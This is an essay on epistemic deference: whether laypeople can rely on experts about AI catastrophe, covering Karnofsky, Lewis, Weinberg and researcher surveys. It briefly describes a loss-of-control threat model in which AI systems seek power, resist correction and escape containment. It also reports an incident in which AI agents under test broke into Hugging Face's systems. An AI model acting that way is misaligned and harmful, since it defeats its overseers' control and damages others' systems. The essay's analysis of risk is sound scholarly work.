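# Dividing the question of AI risk among established disciplines

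## The claim that no field studies AI catastrophe, and the reply

An AI catastrophe is an event in which most of humanity dies, or permanently loses power, because of AI systems that people can no longer control. Loss of control is a weaker condition. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes it as people being unable to reliably steer, limit or stop a system that acts on its own. A company could lose control of a system for an afternoon and then regain it, but in a catastrophe the loss is permanent and harms most of humanity.

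Few people can work out for themselves how likely an AI catastrophe is. On most technical matters they would defer to experts, believing what the experts believe without going through the evidence. Some philosophers turn this habit into a general principle called epistemic modesty, which holds that one's beliefs should follow the balance of expert and peer opinion rather than one's own reading of the arguments. Someone who accepts this principle would ask climate scientists whether the climate is warming, but it is less obvious whom they should ask about AI catastrophe. One answer is that there is nobody to ask, so each of us has to judge the arguments alone.

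### Karnofsky's argument

That answer draws on Holden Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021). Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and whether this might be the most important century in history. These questions differ a little from the question of catastrophe. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He wrote that no expert consensus contradicted these claims, but none supported them the way one supports action on climate change. He called it scary that no "field" of experts was devoted to these topics.

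A field is a community of researchers who share a set of questions and the evidence and skills needed to answer them. Karnofsky showed that AI catastrophe had no such field by listing the questions behind his forecast and the disciplines each would need.

| Sub-question | Disciplines |
|---|---|
| Are AI capabilities becoming more impressive? | AI, history of AI |
| How do AI models compare with animal and human brains? | AI, neuroscience |
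| How do their abilities compare with those of animals? | AI, ethology (the study of animal behaviour) |
| What would it cost to train a large system for a hard task, going by past systems? | AI, curve-fitting |
| What would one predict knowing only the years, researchers and money spent so far? | Philosophy, probability |
| How likely is explosive economic growth this century? | Growth economics, economic history |
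| How much hype has AI attracted in the past? | History |

No job or degree covers this list, and most of its rows are what philosophers call hybridized questions, which need two disciplines at once. Karnofsky argued against treating AI researchers as the authorities on the whole list, partly because they did not seem to be thinking very hard about the matter, and partly because building a technology and forecasting it are separate skills. He compared relying on them alone to asking solar energy developers or oil companies, who know part of the subject, to forecast climate change.

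He also doubted that the question as a whole suits an academic field. Political scientists study how governments and citizens interact, which is different from predicting who will win the next election. Economists ask why recessions happen, while traders ask whether a price will go up. Forecasting transformative AI seemed to him more like predicting an election or a price, since it ends in a single estimate and draws on any discipline that helps. In a footnote he admitted that climate science is an academic field that puts a great deal of effort into forecasting, which weakens his doubt considerably. Universities made room for climate forecasting, so AI forecasting may lack a field only because it is too new.

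Since he wrote, institutions have begun to study AI catastrophe, so it is no longer true that nobody has that job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was guided by more than 100 experts, has a chapter on loss of control. The UN General Assembly has appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a research priority.

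These bodies have not produced an answer that a layperson could adopt through whole-question deference, which means accepting what experts say about the overall conclusion. Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to determine reliably whether and how today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a risk of losing control. In September 2026 the UN panel examined an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel treated the incident as a serious warning, but its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, contains no estimate of the probability or timing of severe loss of control. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, had said in July that science cannot currently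 guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, but that is not a view on how likely the harm is.

Karnofsky argued against waiting for an expert consensus. He imagined a sceptic who finds the whole discussion small, homogeneous and insular, and who asks to hear about it again when hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached agreement. Karnofsky accepted that description but gave three reasons not to wait. Transformative AI might arrive before the consensus did. If the case had a fatal flaw, wider attention was the best way to find it, since his colleagues had already looked for one and had paid outside experts to review their reports. And people who ignore every hypothesis without a consensus behind it will never be early to notice a true one. But he asked readers to look hard for errors first, and he defended going ahead without a consensus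 only for those who had done so. His claim is therefore less crude than "There are no experts, so my opinion is as good as anyone's."

### The reply

Karnofsky's own table suggests how a defender of deference might answer him. No field covers the list, but economists study growth, neuroscientists study brains, and each row names somebody who knows more than the reader does. Set out in steps, the reply runs:

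1. A person may rely on independent judgement about a question only where no experts on it exist.
2. The question of AI catastrophe divides into sub-questions, and those do have experts.
3. So a person may not rely on independent judgement about AI catastrophe.

The reply instead recommends piecewise deference. One takes each field's collective answer to its own sub-question, along with the spread of opinion within the field, and derives the overall conclusion from them.

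The opening premise is stronger than it may look. In *Deference to Experts*, Alex Worsnip separates the modest claim that expert testimony deserves significant weight from the much more demanding claim that laypeople should set their own judgement aside altogether. Only the second claim supports the word "only" in the premise. Philosophers who defend it argue that laypeople assess evidence less reliably than experts do and overrate their own assessments, so combining their judgement with the experts' is likely to make the result less accurate. Jennifer Lackey objects that total deference would oblige people to believe experts who say something obviously absurd. Worsnip finds her objection forceful against deferring to a single expert but less so against deferring to a broad consensus, because true science often sounds absurd. That seems right, though it means that the premise is safest where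 the experts in a field agree.

Michael Huemer, whose argument Worsnip also reports, holds that an amateur should suspend judgement when specialists disagree. He reasons that if specialists cannot settle a question with the evidence they have, it must be hard, and an amateur is even less likely to settle it. A reader who rejects piecewise deference because machine learning researchers disagree about the future of AI therefore needs some further reason to trust their own judgement over the researchers'.

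It is also hard to decide who counts as an expert. Experts could be identified by public status, which is easy to see but does not guarantee that they are right, or by a reliable record of being right, which is hard for an outsider to check. Worsnip thinks neither standard works well as it stands. The problem is worse for AI catastrophe, because nobody has a track record on catastrophes that have not happened.

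Even if one grants both premises, the conclusion does not quite follow, because having experts on every part of a question does not guarantee having an expert on the whole. A patient may have a heart specialist and a kidney specialist and still have nobody who has thought about what the heart drug will do to the kidneys. The reply also needs the premise that the verdicts on the parts settle the overall question, and an earlier essay on modesty comes closer to supplying it.

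### Lewis's version

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) is about belief in general. Lewis, who was working on catastrophic biological risks at the time, defends a strong form of modesty: in virtually all cases the views of one's epistemic peers and superiors should dominate one's own, which should count for no more than the view of any other single peer. (An epistemic peer is someone equally likely to be right about the matter.)

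In Lewis's central case, two peers, Adam and Beatrice, disagree about whether a tree is an oak. Adam's probability is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. An outsider who knew only these numbers and that the two were equally reliable would have no reason to favour either, and would settle on 0.6. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, since they too know that each is as likely as the other to have made a mistake. Adam may want to add that he has looked closely at the leaves, but his 0.8 already takes them into account, so he would be counting them twice. The case for averaging is stronger with more peers. If the guesses of *n* people scatter independently around the truth with standard deviation σ, the average has a typical error of σ/√*n*, so ten people cut the error to about a third and a hundred cut it to a tenth. The gain shrinks when people copy one another or share a bias. People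 should defer to a superior rather than average, because their own guess adds nothing to the superior's, just as a sundial adds nothing to an atomic clock.

Lewis offers a practical rule for any question, which is to find the plausible expert class, the group best placed to answer it. On whether to raise the minimum wage, for example, that class is economists. Lewis says that, whatever one thinks of the arguments, one should believe the answer the group converges on, or have little confidence in any answer if the group does not converge.

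It is hard to identify the relevant class of experts. Suppose someone in the early 1940s asked whether a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones was coming. Explosives experts would generally have said no, but physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. One had to know something about the answer to see that the question was about physics. Lewis concedes that choosing among experts in this way starts to look like judging the matter oneself.

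His remedy, which he credits to discussions with Eric Drexler, is to be immodest only about the "web of belief" and stay modest about "the weights". A person works out independently which considerations bear on a question and how they connect, then relies on expert consensus for how likely or strong each one is. In his example, early astronomers would have given the wrong answer about whether space travel was feasible, though they might seem the obvious people to ask. They agreed with the first rocket scientists on the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but disagreed about whether anyone could produce it, a question on which astronomers had no special knowledge. Someone who mapped the considerations before consulting experts would have seen that this question was crucial and that rocket scientists were the people to ask.

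This is the most careful form of the reply to Karnofsky. Under it, readers can use some independent judgement in drawing the web, but have no say over the probabilities. Lewis points out a drawback in a footnote. A Christian apologist could agree with scientists that Jesus is very unlikely to have risen from the dead naturally, then insist that the real question is whether he rose supernaturally, which would make philosophers of religion the experts. Redrawing the web would thus give the apologist a friendlier panel. Lewis finds the overall balance hard to judge, but thinks the amended rule still amounts to fairly strong modesty. It may not when the web is contested, because whoever draws the web also decides whose opinions count.

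Lewis thinks people should look beyond their own judgment even when a question has no experts. They can consult more distant experts, or ask whether a crowd of reasonable people who looked into the matter would agree. He describes his own area as so little studied that it had yet to settle its basic methods, and says that doing this made him less confident in his own results. If Lewis is right, Karnofsky's readers have less freedom to rely on their own judgment than they suppose, even if Karnofsky is correct that no field studies AI catastrophe.

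### The five-part argument

The five-part argument helps show what piecewise deference would involve. It is an illustrative case for AI catastrophe made of five connected claims, one for each of five fields.

1. **Capability** (machine learning): developers will build AI systems that outperform people at most of the work through which people hold power.
2. **Power-seeking aims** (decision theory, the study of what an agent with given goals and beliefs should choose): some of these systems will have aims that give them reason to gain power and resist correction.
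3. **Failed containment** (computer security): the technical barriers meant to hold such systems will not hold them.
4. **Fast and wide use** (economics): firms and governments will adopt the systems quickly, and for work that matters.
5. **Failure to adjust** (history of technology): laws and institutions will not adapt before the harm is past undoing.

Bengio and colleagues have published a related list of three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and an enabling deployment environment. The environment includes how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it has permission to do, so it covers parts of both containment and use.

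*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) uses only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an economic treatment, uses four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over (*p*₂), that its objectives conflict with those of humans (*p*₃), and that it is non-corrigible, meaning that people cannot correct it (*p*₄). If AI arrives and takes over, disaster follows either from conflicting objectives or, where the objectives started out right, from a system that nobody can correct. The probability of disaster is therefore *p*₁*p*₂[*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃)*p*₄].

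The subject matter doesn't require any one of these divisions. No discipline studies whether extremely powerful AI would destroy humanity, and we can identify relevant experts only after dividing that premise into questions of aims, containment, use and adjustment. The five-part argument deliberately follows the borders of existing fields, so it gives the reply to Karnofsky about as favourable a test as it could have. Even so, its assignment of questions to fields is open to dispute. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the disagreement over whether AI will transform society depends less on technical knowledge than on competing views of history and technological change, and they call for a broader notion of expertise on the question. If they are right, machine learning researchers may not be the right people, or the only ones, to judge how far capability will go.

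The five-part argument covers loss of control but not deliberate misuse, such as a group using AI to make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues also treat malicious use as a separate category of risk. The two categories can overlap, since a person's deliberate act may lead to a system that no one can stop. Bengio and colleagues note that somebody could instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or in the belief that AI ought to be free of it, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions people who release highly autonomous systems on purpose. The argument also omits a slower route, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they gradually lose control without any system seizing it. Rejecting the argument therefore would not show that AI catastrophe is impossible.

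Suppose all five fields reached clear verdicts on their claims. Would those verdicts determine how likely AI catastrophe is, or could two people accept them all and still reach very different conclusions? And which important questions, such as how likely containment is to fail if the system inside is highly capable and trying to get out, belong to none of the fields?

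## What makes a field responsible for a question

A reader who tries piecewise deference has to know which questions each field is responsible for. Many economists have opinions about AI catastrophe, but those opinions are not automatically findings of economics. A field is responsible for a question only if its members can answer it reliably. Reliable answers require evidence and skill. They also depend on whether the members have studied that specific question, whether they find out when they are wrong, and whether their findings hold in the circumstances it concerns.

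### Evidence and skill

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne defines a field by its questions. These can be extremely narrow, so his fields need not match university departments, and their borders can blur, as they do between biochemistry and molecular biology. An expert has enough relevant evidence to answer the field's questions "reliably or responsibly", and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Expertise in this sense is separate from credentials and public standing. It is also relative to a time. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, though many of his views were wrong, because he had enough of the relevant evidence and knew how to evaluate it.

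The Newton example shows why this definition cannot settle whom to believe. The word "responsibly" covers experts who do everything right with evidence that happens to mislead them. That is fair to the experts, but someone deciding whether to defer to them needs a definition that uses "reliably" instead, since a careful answer is of little use if it was unlikely to be true.

Ballantyne is mainly interested in trespassers, people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they are not. Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for chemistry, asserted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such effects, Pauling accused them of fraud. Most trespassing is harder to spot because it happens on hybridized questions, which need evidence from several fields, skills from several fields, or both. Karnofsky's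 list is full of such questions. Explaining the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, for example, requires palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers.

A field can make up for missing evidence more easily than for missing skill. An economist estimating how fast firms will adopt AI can take figures on its abilities from machine learning researchers and use economic methods for the rest. But an economist who cannot tell a good capability test from a bad one may not know which figures to take.

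Trespassers can acquire the other field's expertise or retreat to a narrower question that their own field can answer. Piecewise deference depends on the second option working, but in Ballantyne's example the narrower question also needs several fields. A metaphysician who no longer wants to say whether humans are free might say only whether freedom is compatible with causal determinism. Experimental philosophers have evidence about the intuitions behind that debate, and philosophers of science study the laws of nature it involves.

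Some trespassers defend their judgments by saying that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence already settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks they can rarely support any of these claims, and psychologists have tested whether skills do carry over.

### Attention

Samuel Wineburg, an educational psychologist, gave professional historians and high school seniors a set of conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington. Specialists in American history explained the events best, followed by the other historians and then the students. People can also fail to apply a skill when the setting changes in a way that seems trivial. Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems with pencil and paper. People also apply skills where they don't fit. When researchers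 told middle school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number. Most of these subjects were children, and trained researchers may do better, but Wineburg's professional historians also did less well outside their speciality.

A responsible field therefore needs members who have worked on the exact question. Outsiders can easily mistake a neighbouring question for the right one. Lewis points out in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that public health experts know a great deal about the effects of smoking but usually much less about the effects of nicotine.

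A few recent papers by people who know one another are not enough to establish a field's verdict on a question, however able those people are. Levy and Savulescu (2020), in *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic*, say that outsiders should defer on climate science and vaccines because many different kinds of people have probed those questions many times. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, plenty of people understood infectious disease, but they did not know what share of infected people had no symptoms, so they could not work out how deadly the virus was, and epidemiologists' predictions differed dramatically. Levy and Savulescu warned against trusting even an emerging majority at that stage, because there had not been enough time for replication and outside criticism, and the agreement might be groupthink.

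### Feedback

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that expert intuition is often flawed, while Gary Klein studied cases where it works. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that an intuitive judgement is likely to be good only if the environment is predictable enough and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for instance, could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. But when Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt he could predict how well each would do, and results from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity. He still felt confident after seeing those results, so confidence is a poor guide to whether an expert is right.

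This research is about intuition, and researchers usually have something better. A mathematician can check a proof and a chemist can repeat an experiment without intuition trained over decades. Proofs and experiments are also ways of finding mistakes, so the test should be whether mistakes on a given kind of question come to light by any method. Where they do not, disputes can last indefinitely. Levy and Savulescu argue that economists have long disagreed over tax rates because a tax change alters one element of a vast system, which makes its effects hard to tell from noise.

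*Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* argues that if experts are people with special access to the truth, only someone who already knows the truth can identify them. This is a difficulty for any such test. The feedback test requires less knowledge, since an outsider who doesn't know the right answer to the question at hand can still find out whether researchers have ever dropped a view because the results went against it. For an event that has never happened, though, any feedback must come from similar questions, and somebody still has to judge whether they are similar enough.

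### Scope

A finding holds under conditions that the researchers may never have stated. The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg gives an example in *Science and trans-science* (1972). Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. Regulators were interested in a yearly dose of about 150 millirems, or roughly 0.15 roentgens. If mutations rise in proportion to the dose, this dose raises the natural rate by 0.15/30, or 0.5 per cent. But indirect evidence suggested that at low doses the increase follows the square of the dose. If that relationship holds all the way up to 30 roentgens, the increase is only (0.15/30)², or 0.0025 per cent, which is 200 times smaller. The high-dose finding was sound, but anyone who applied it to low doses was relying on a scope condition, a circumstance taken for granted, that the experiments had not tested.

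Scope conditions also limit the conditional claims that experts use to avoid trespassing on other fields. An economist who doesn't know whether AI will match human workers can still say what would happen to wages if it did. Ballantyne treats such claims, of the form "if another field shows that p is true, then q follows", as part of the expert's own field. That is too generous when p itself breaks a scope condition. Economists learned how wages behave in economies where people did most of the work, so what they learned may not support predictions about an economy where people no longer do.

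### The bomb and the rocket

The explosives experts in Lewis's atomic bomb example would have given the wrong answer, yet they would have passed nearly every test. They had evidence, skill and careers spent studying the power of explosives, and they learned at once whether a new one worked. But their knowledge applied only to explosives that release chemical energy, and an atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting nuclei. They had little reason to state this limit, since nobody had ever made any other kind of explosive.

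To detect a problem like this from outside, Lewis suggests asking whether members of the two groups have talked, and which way opinion moved when they did. Lewis also suggests looking for a third party that has heard both sides, as the American and German governments had before they acted on the physicists' view. These are good checks, but an ordinary person in 1942 could not have made them, because the work was secret. The physicists' own feedback was also incomplete. Nobody set off a nuclear weapon until July 1945, so until then their feedback came from experiments on parts of the problem.

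The astronomers in Lewis's spaceflight example made a simpler mistake. They called spaceflight infeasible, but they lacked the evidence and skill to judge whether anyone could build a powerful enough engine. They could properly have said that spaceflight was possible if such an engine was. Studying space did not qualify them to answer this question, and a reader who chooses experts by topic will make the same mistake.

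Weinberg thought someone could have answered the question. He used almost the same example, a rocket engine with enough thrust for a crewed flight to the Moon, to illustrate a strictly scientific issue that experts could in principle settle by debate and mutual criticism, in contrast to questions for which no such experts exist.

### Trans-science

Weinberg called a question of fact trans-scientific if it can be stated in the language of science but science cannot answer it. His leading example was the effect of low doses of radiation. Geneticists knew which experiment they needed to determine whether 150 millirems raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent, but they could not run it because it required too many mice. It would take about 8 billion at the 95 per cent confidence level and 195 million at 60 per cent.

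The chance of a catastrophic reactor accident is closer to the subject of AI. Engineers estimate it by drawing a tree of the ways components could fail and combining the known failure rates, which gives something like one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted such figures because nobody can prove that the tree includes every way of failing, and because the probability is too small to check. He imagined running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, or ten million reactor-years. If the estimate were right, one would expect a single accident in that time, but there would be about a 37 per cent chance (1/*e*) of seeing none. Even an experiment this large could hardly distinguish the estimate from an estimate half as large.

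Science cannot answer some other questions for different reasons. During the Cuban missile crisis President Kennedy had to guess what Khrushchev would do, and social scientists cannot predict one person's choices, or an event that depends on a unique combination of many people's choices, the way physicists predict the path of a projectile. Weinberg also included questions of value among those science cannot answer, such as which research most deserves money. The probability of AI catastrophe is not a question of value, but it resembles the other examples in that nobody can run the trial and the outcome depends partly on what particular companies and governments decide.

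A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to wait for experts. Better measurement may answer some of what people now ask about AI systems, as large computers made some problems in social science solvable, but waiting will not help with a question about a unique event.

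Dividing a question can separate its scientific part from the rest. Suppose that every safety rod in a boiling water reactor fails at the moment the turbine trips. Weinberg wrote that all the experts agree a catastrophe would follow unless someone had taken further precautions. But whether all the rods can ever fail together is trans-scientific, and experts with sound credentials disagree about it. So nuclear engineers were responsible for the claim about what would happen if the rods failed, but no field was responsible for whether they could all fail. The engineers' opinion on that was still better informed than a layperson's, and Weinberg wanted scientists to use such knowledge to bring discipline to public debate. But he thought they first had to make clear where science ended, and that they were often reluctant to do so, which means readers cannot count on experts to say when they have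 left their field. In the bitter argument over low doses of radiation, for example, neither the critics John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin nor the many nuclear scientists who opposed them were quite willing to call the question unresolvable.

### Verdicts, opinions and silence

Experts usually answer when asked, so an answer alone does not show that anyone has studied the question. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* describes a poll of experts on two flame retardants. Respondents could state "very low confidence", but they complained that they had no box for "out of my expertise" or "I don't know", a distinction they rightly considered very important. Very low confidence is a result of research when it comes from a toxicologist who has read the studies and found them weak, but it reveals almost nothing about the chemicals when it comes from someone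 who has never read them. A poll that offers one box for both averages the two answers together.

*Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) argues that asking experts for their judgements should build on the best research available, rather than serve as a cheap alternative to it. The kind of verdict that piecewise deference requires comes from that research. A survey can report such a verdict if one exists, but otherwise it collects opinions.

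Silence is easy to misread in the other direction. If the researchers in some field have published no warnings about a danger, a reader may take them to be denying it. Whether silence is evidence depends on how likely it would have been if the danger were real:

odds of danger after silence = odds before × P(silence if the danger is real) / P(silence if it is not)

A field's silence about a danger is strong evidence against it only if the field's members have been looking. Suppose nobody would warn of a danger that did not exist, and a real one would have drawn a warning with a probability of 90 per cent. Silence then has a probability of 0.1 if the danger is real and 1 if it is not, so the odds that it is real should fall to a tenth of what they were. If hardly anyone in the field has looked, so that a real danger would have drawn a warning with a probability of only 5 per cent, the odds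 should fall by only a twentieth.

### Narrow fields and empty ones

A critic of Karnofsky could appeal to Ballantyne's definition. If a field can be as narrow as one likes, then every question defines a field, including how likely AI catastrophe is, and no question can belong to no field.

But a field can be defined without having any members. Lewis says he may be the world's leading expert on how many DALYs a doctor averts in a career (a DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death), because no one else has really looked into it. His field may have only one member, with no colleagues to catch his errors. He is reassured that his estimate fits the view of experts on a broader question, who believe medicine played a minor part in improving human health. But he also suspects that a specialist in his methods would do better, so he trusts his result less. When a question is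 assigned to a field with no members, readers don't have even one expert to defer to.

Defining a field broadly brings in the wrong people. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, reports that they found it hard to say where one area of expertise ended and another began. Some proposed that a trained scientist can speak about a neighbouring field better than a layperson but less well than a specialist. Wineburg's historians fit this pattern. The practical answer is to look for people who have worked on the question, whatever their department, and to expect less of others the further their work is from it.

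In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the blogger Noah Smith makes a more hostile objection. He argues that Ballantyne never explains who assigns questions to fields, and that in practice groups of experts mostly certify one another. Some of them, he says, are "squatters" who claim a question they cannot answer. His example is the "freshwater" school of macroeconomists, who in his view cited one another and won Nobel prizes for models that bore little resemblance to reality. Such a group would pass any test of attention but, if Smith's account is fair, would fail a test of feedback, which is a good reason to require both.

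Smith also thinks outsiders sometimes do better than the experts responsible for a question, as when the journalist Zeynep Tufekci argued for masks early in the pandemic against official guidance and proved right. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that trespassers can point to relevant skills and evidence of their own more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that to be justified they also need a refined sense of how and to whom to defer. Outsiders have a reason to defer to the field responsible for a question, though that field does not have the sole right to answer it.

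### A checklist for the five fields

Some of these tests matter more than others. If the members of a field lack the evidence or the skill, their answer deserves little more weight than any educated person's. If their only failing is that they haven't worked on the question, they may answer it later, and their knowledge of related questions is useful in the meantime. Experts without feedback can still expose bad arguments and list possible failures, as reactor engineers do, but their final numerical estimate deserves little trust. An answer that fails only the test of scope can still be stated as a conditional claim, which holds as long as the circumstances it assumes do.

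Neil Levy doubts that outsiders can apply such criteria at all. *No Trespassing!* (2024) notes that agreement among experts counts for more when they reach their views independently, but scientists constantly have to rely on one another, and it takes expertise in the field to tell healthy reliance from groupthink. His objection is stronger against the scope test than against the attention test, since an outsider may not know what a field's members take for granted but can look for published work on the exact question. This is a reason for readers to spend most of their effort on scope, and to put the question to people in neighbouring fields as well.

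| Test | What to ask of the field | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Do its members have the evidence this question needs, or does some of it lie in another field? | Astronomers on rocket engines |
| Skill | Can they interpret that evidence well? | A chemist on vitamin C and cancer |
| Attention | Have many of them, using different methods, studied this very question? | Public health experts on nicotine |
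| Feedback | If they were wrong, would they find out? | Engineers on the rate of catastrophic reactor accidents |
| Scope | What do they take for granted, and does it hold in this case? | Explosives experts on the atomic bomb |
| Kind of answer | Is it a verdict from research, an opinion given on request, or silence? If silence, have they been looking? | A respondent who ticks "very low confidence" for want of a "don't know" box |

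## Machine learning and computer security on capability and containment

Machine learning researchers are the obvious people to ask about the capability claim in the five-part argument, and computer security researchers about containment. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has surveyed machine learning researchers four times since 2016, so many of their forecasts are on record. Security researchers have made few forecasts about AI, but they have decades of experience with barriers that failed.

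### What the surveys found

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers a 2022 survey of 738 people who had recently published at one of two leading conferences and an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading venues. The researchers asked most respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The combined forecast in 2023 gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

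Grace and colleagues instead asked a smaller group to estimate when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of this by 2037 and a 50 per cent chance only by 2116.

| Wave | Respondents | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
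| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so anyone who gives machines an even chance of doing every task by 2047 should presumably give them about the same chance of doing every occupation by then. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap between the two forecasts. The questions differed a little, in that only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue undisturbed. The people asked about occupations had also just made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to name a job that machines would take over last. Thinking about the hardest job first could well lead someone to forecast a later date, but a person with a settled view would be unlikely to move it by 70 years.

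Other changes in wording also affected the answers. When the researchers fixed the probabilities and asked for years, the answers put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away. When they fixed the years and asked for probabilities, it was 34 years away. They also asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they joined it. Extrapolating from those answers gave a median of 19 years.

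The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that many survey respondents made up an answer on the spot. They had invented a new computer vision program or helped robot arms assemble cars, and may never have thought about human-level AI in the surveys' terms. If so, anyone who defers to "the machine learning verdict" of 2047 is relying on one of several dates that the same community would have given on the same day.

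Even that number has to be constructed from the survey answers. Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement calls. An average can also hide a split. Suppose half of a group is certain that machines will do every task by 2030 and the other half is certain that it will take until 2130. The average curve reaches 50 per cent in 2030 and stays there for a century, so one extra respondent could determine whether the "even chance" date is 2030 or 2130. The real answers are less extreme, but they range widely. The 2023 forecast has a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 one only because more people took part, and Grace and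 colleagues warn that individual predictions had not converged.

Part of the result holds despite the changes in wording. In 2023 both groups gave at least a 10 per cent chance by 2037, which shows that these researchers did not consider the capability claim far-fetched.

### The forecasting record

Researchers whose answers depend on wording might still be right on average. Alexander checked the 2016 wave, in which Grace's respondents predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Of those he could grade by 2023, six came later than the median forecast and six came earlier. Only one forecast failed badly. The researchers had been 90 per cent sure that AI would have beaten the best human players of Angry Birds by then, but it had not.

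The 2022 wave did much worse on the same milestones. Nine came earlier than predicted and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90 per cent confidence intervals. Some had already happened before the survey, such as a poker program beating champions in 2019, which respondents expected in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that they had placed between four and ten years away. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones also barely correlated with the actual order, with a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.2.

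Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds right, such as five for a medium-sized problem, whatever year it is. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for a typical milestone moved back three years, half the six years it would have moved if people had kept predicting the same wait. If he is right, the 2016 respondents did well partly because the number of years people usually pick happened to be accurate.

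More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, many of them from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* series, which polls AI experts, people with strong forecasting records and the general public. The forecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that developments company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

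Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94 per cent by September. In December 2024 Grace's group surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again, and their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

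One could accept the researchers' forecasts but move every date earlier to correct for this. Even a strict believer in epistemic modesty could approve, because the correction relies on the experts' record rather than a personal assessment of the evidence about AI. But it isn't clear how far to move the dates. By Alexander's count, the 2016 respondents showed no bias in either direction. Todd's misses aren't independent, because several came from doubting that the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. And most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. They underestimated what AI could do in tests, which are quite different from the work through which people hold power.

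### Researchers on the whole question

Grace's team also asked 1,321 of the 2023 respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is nearly the same as AI catastrophe, but it also includes extinction through deliberate misuse. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, so a minority must have given much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these answers with those an audience at Harvard gave to an adapted version of the question. The audience's median fell between 40 and 60 per cent, which mostly shows how much the result depends on who attends.

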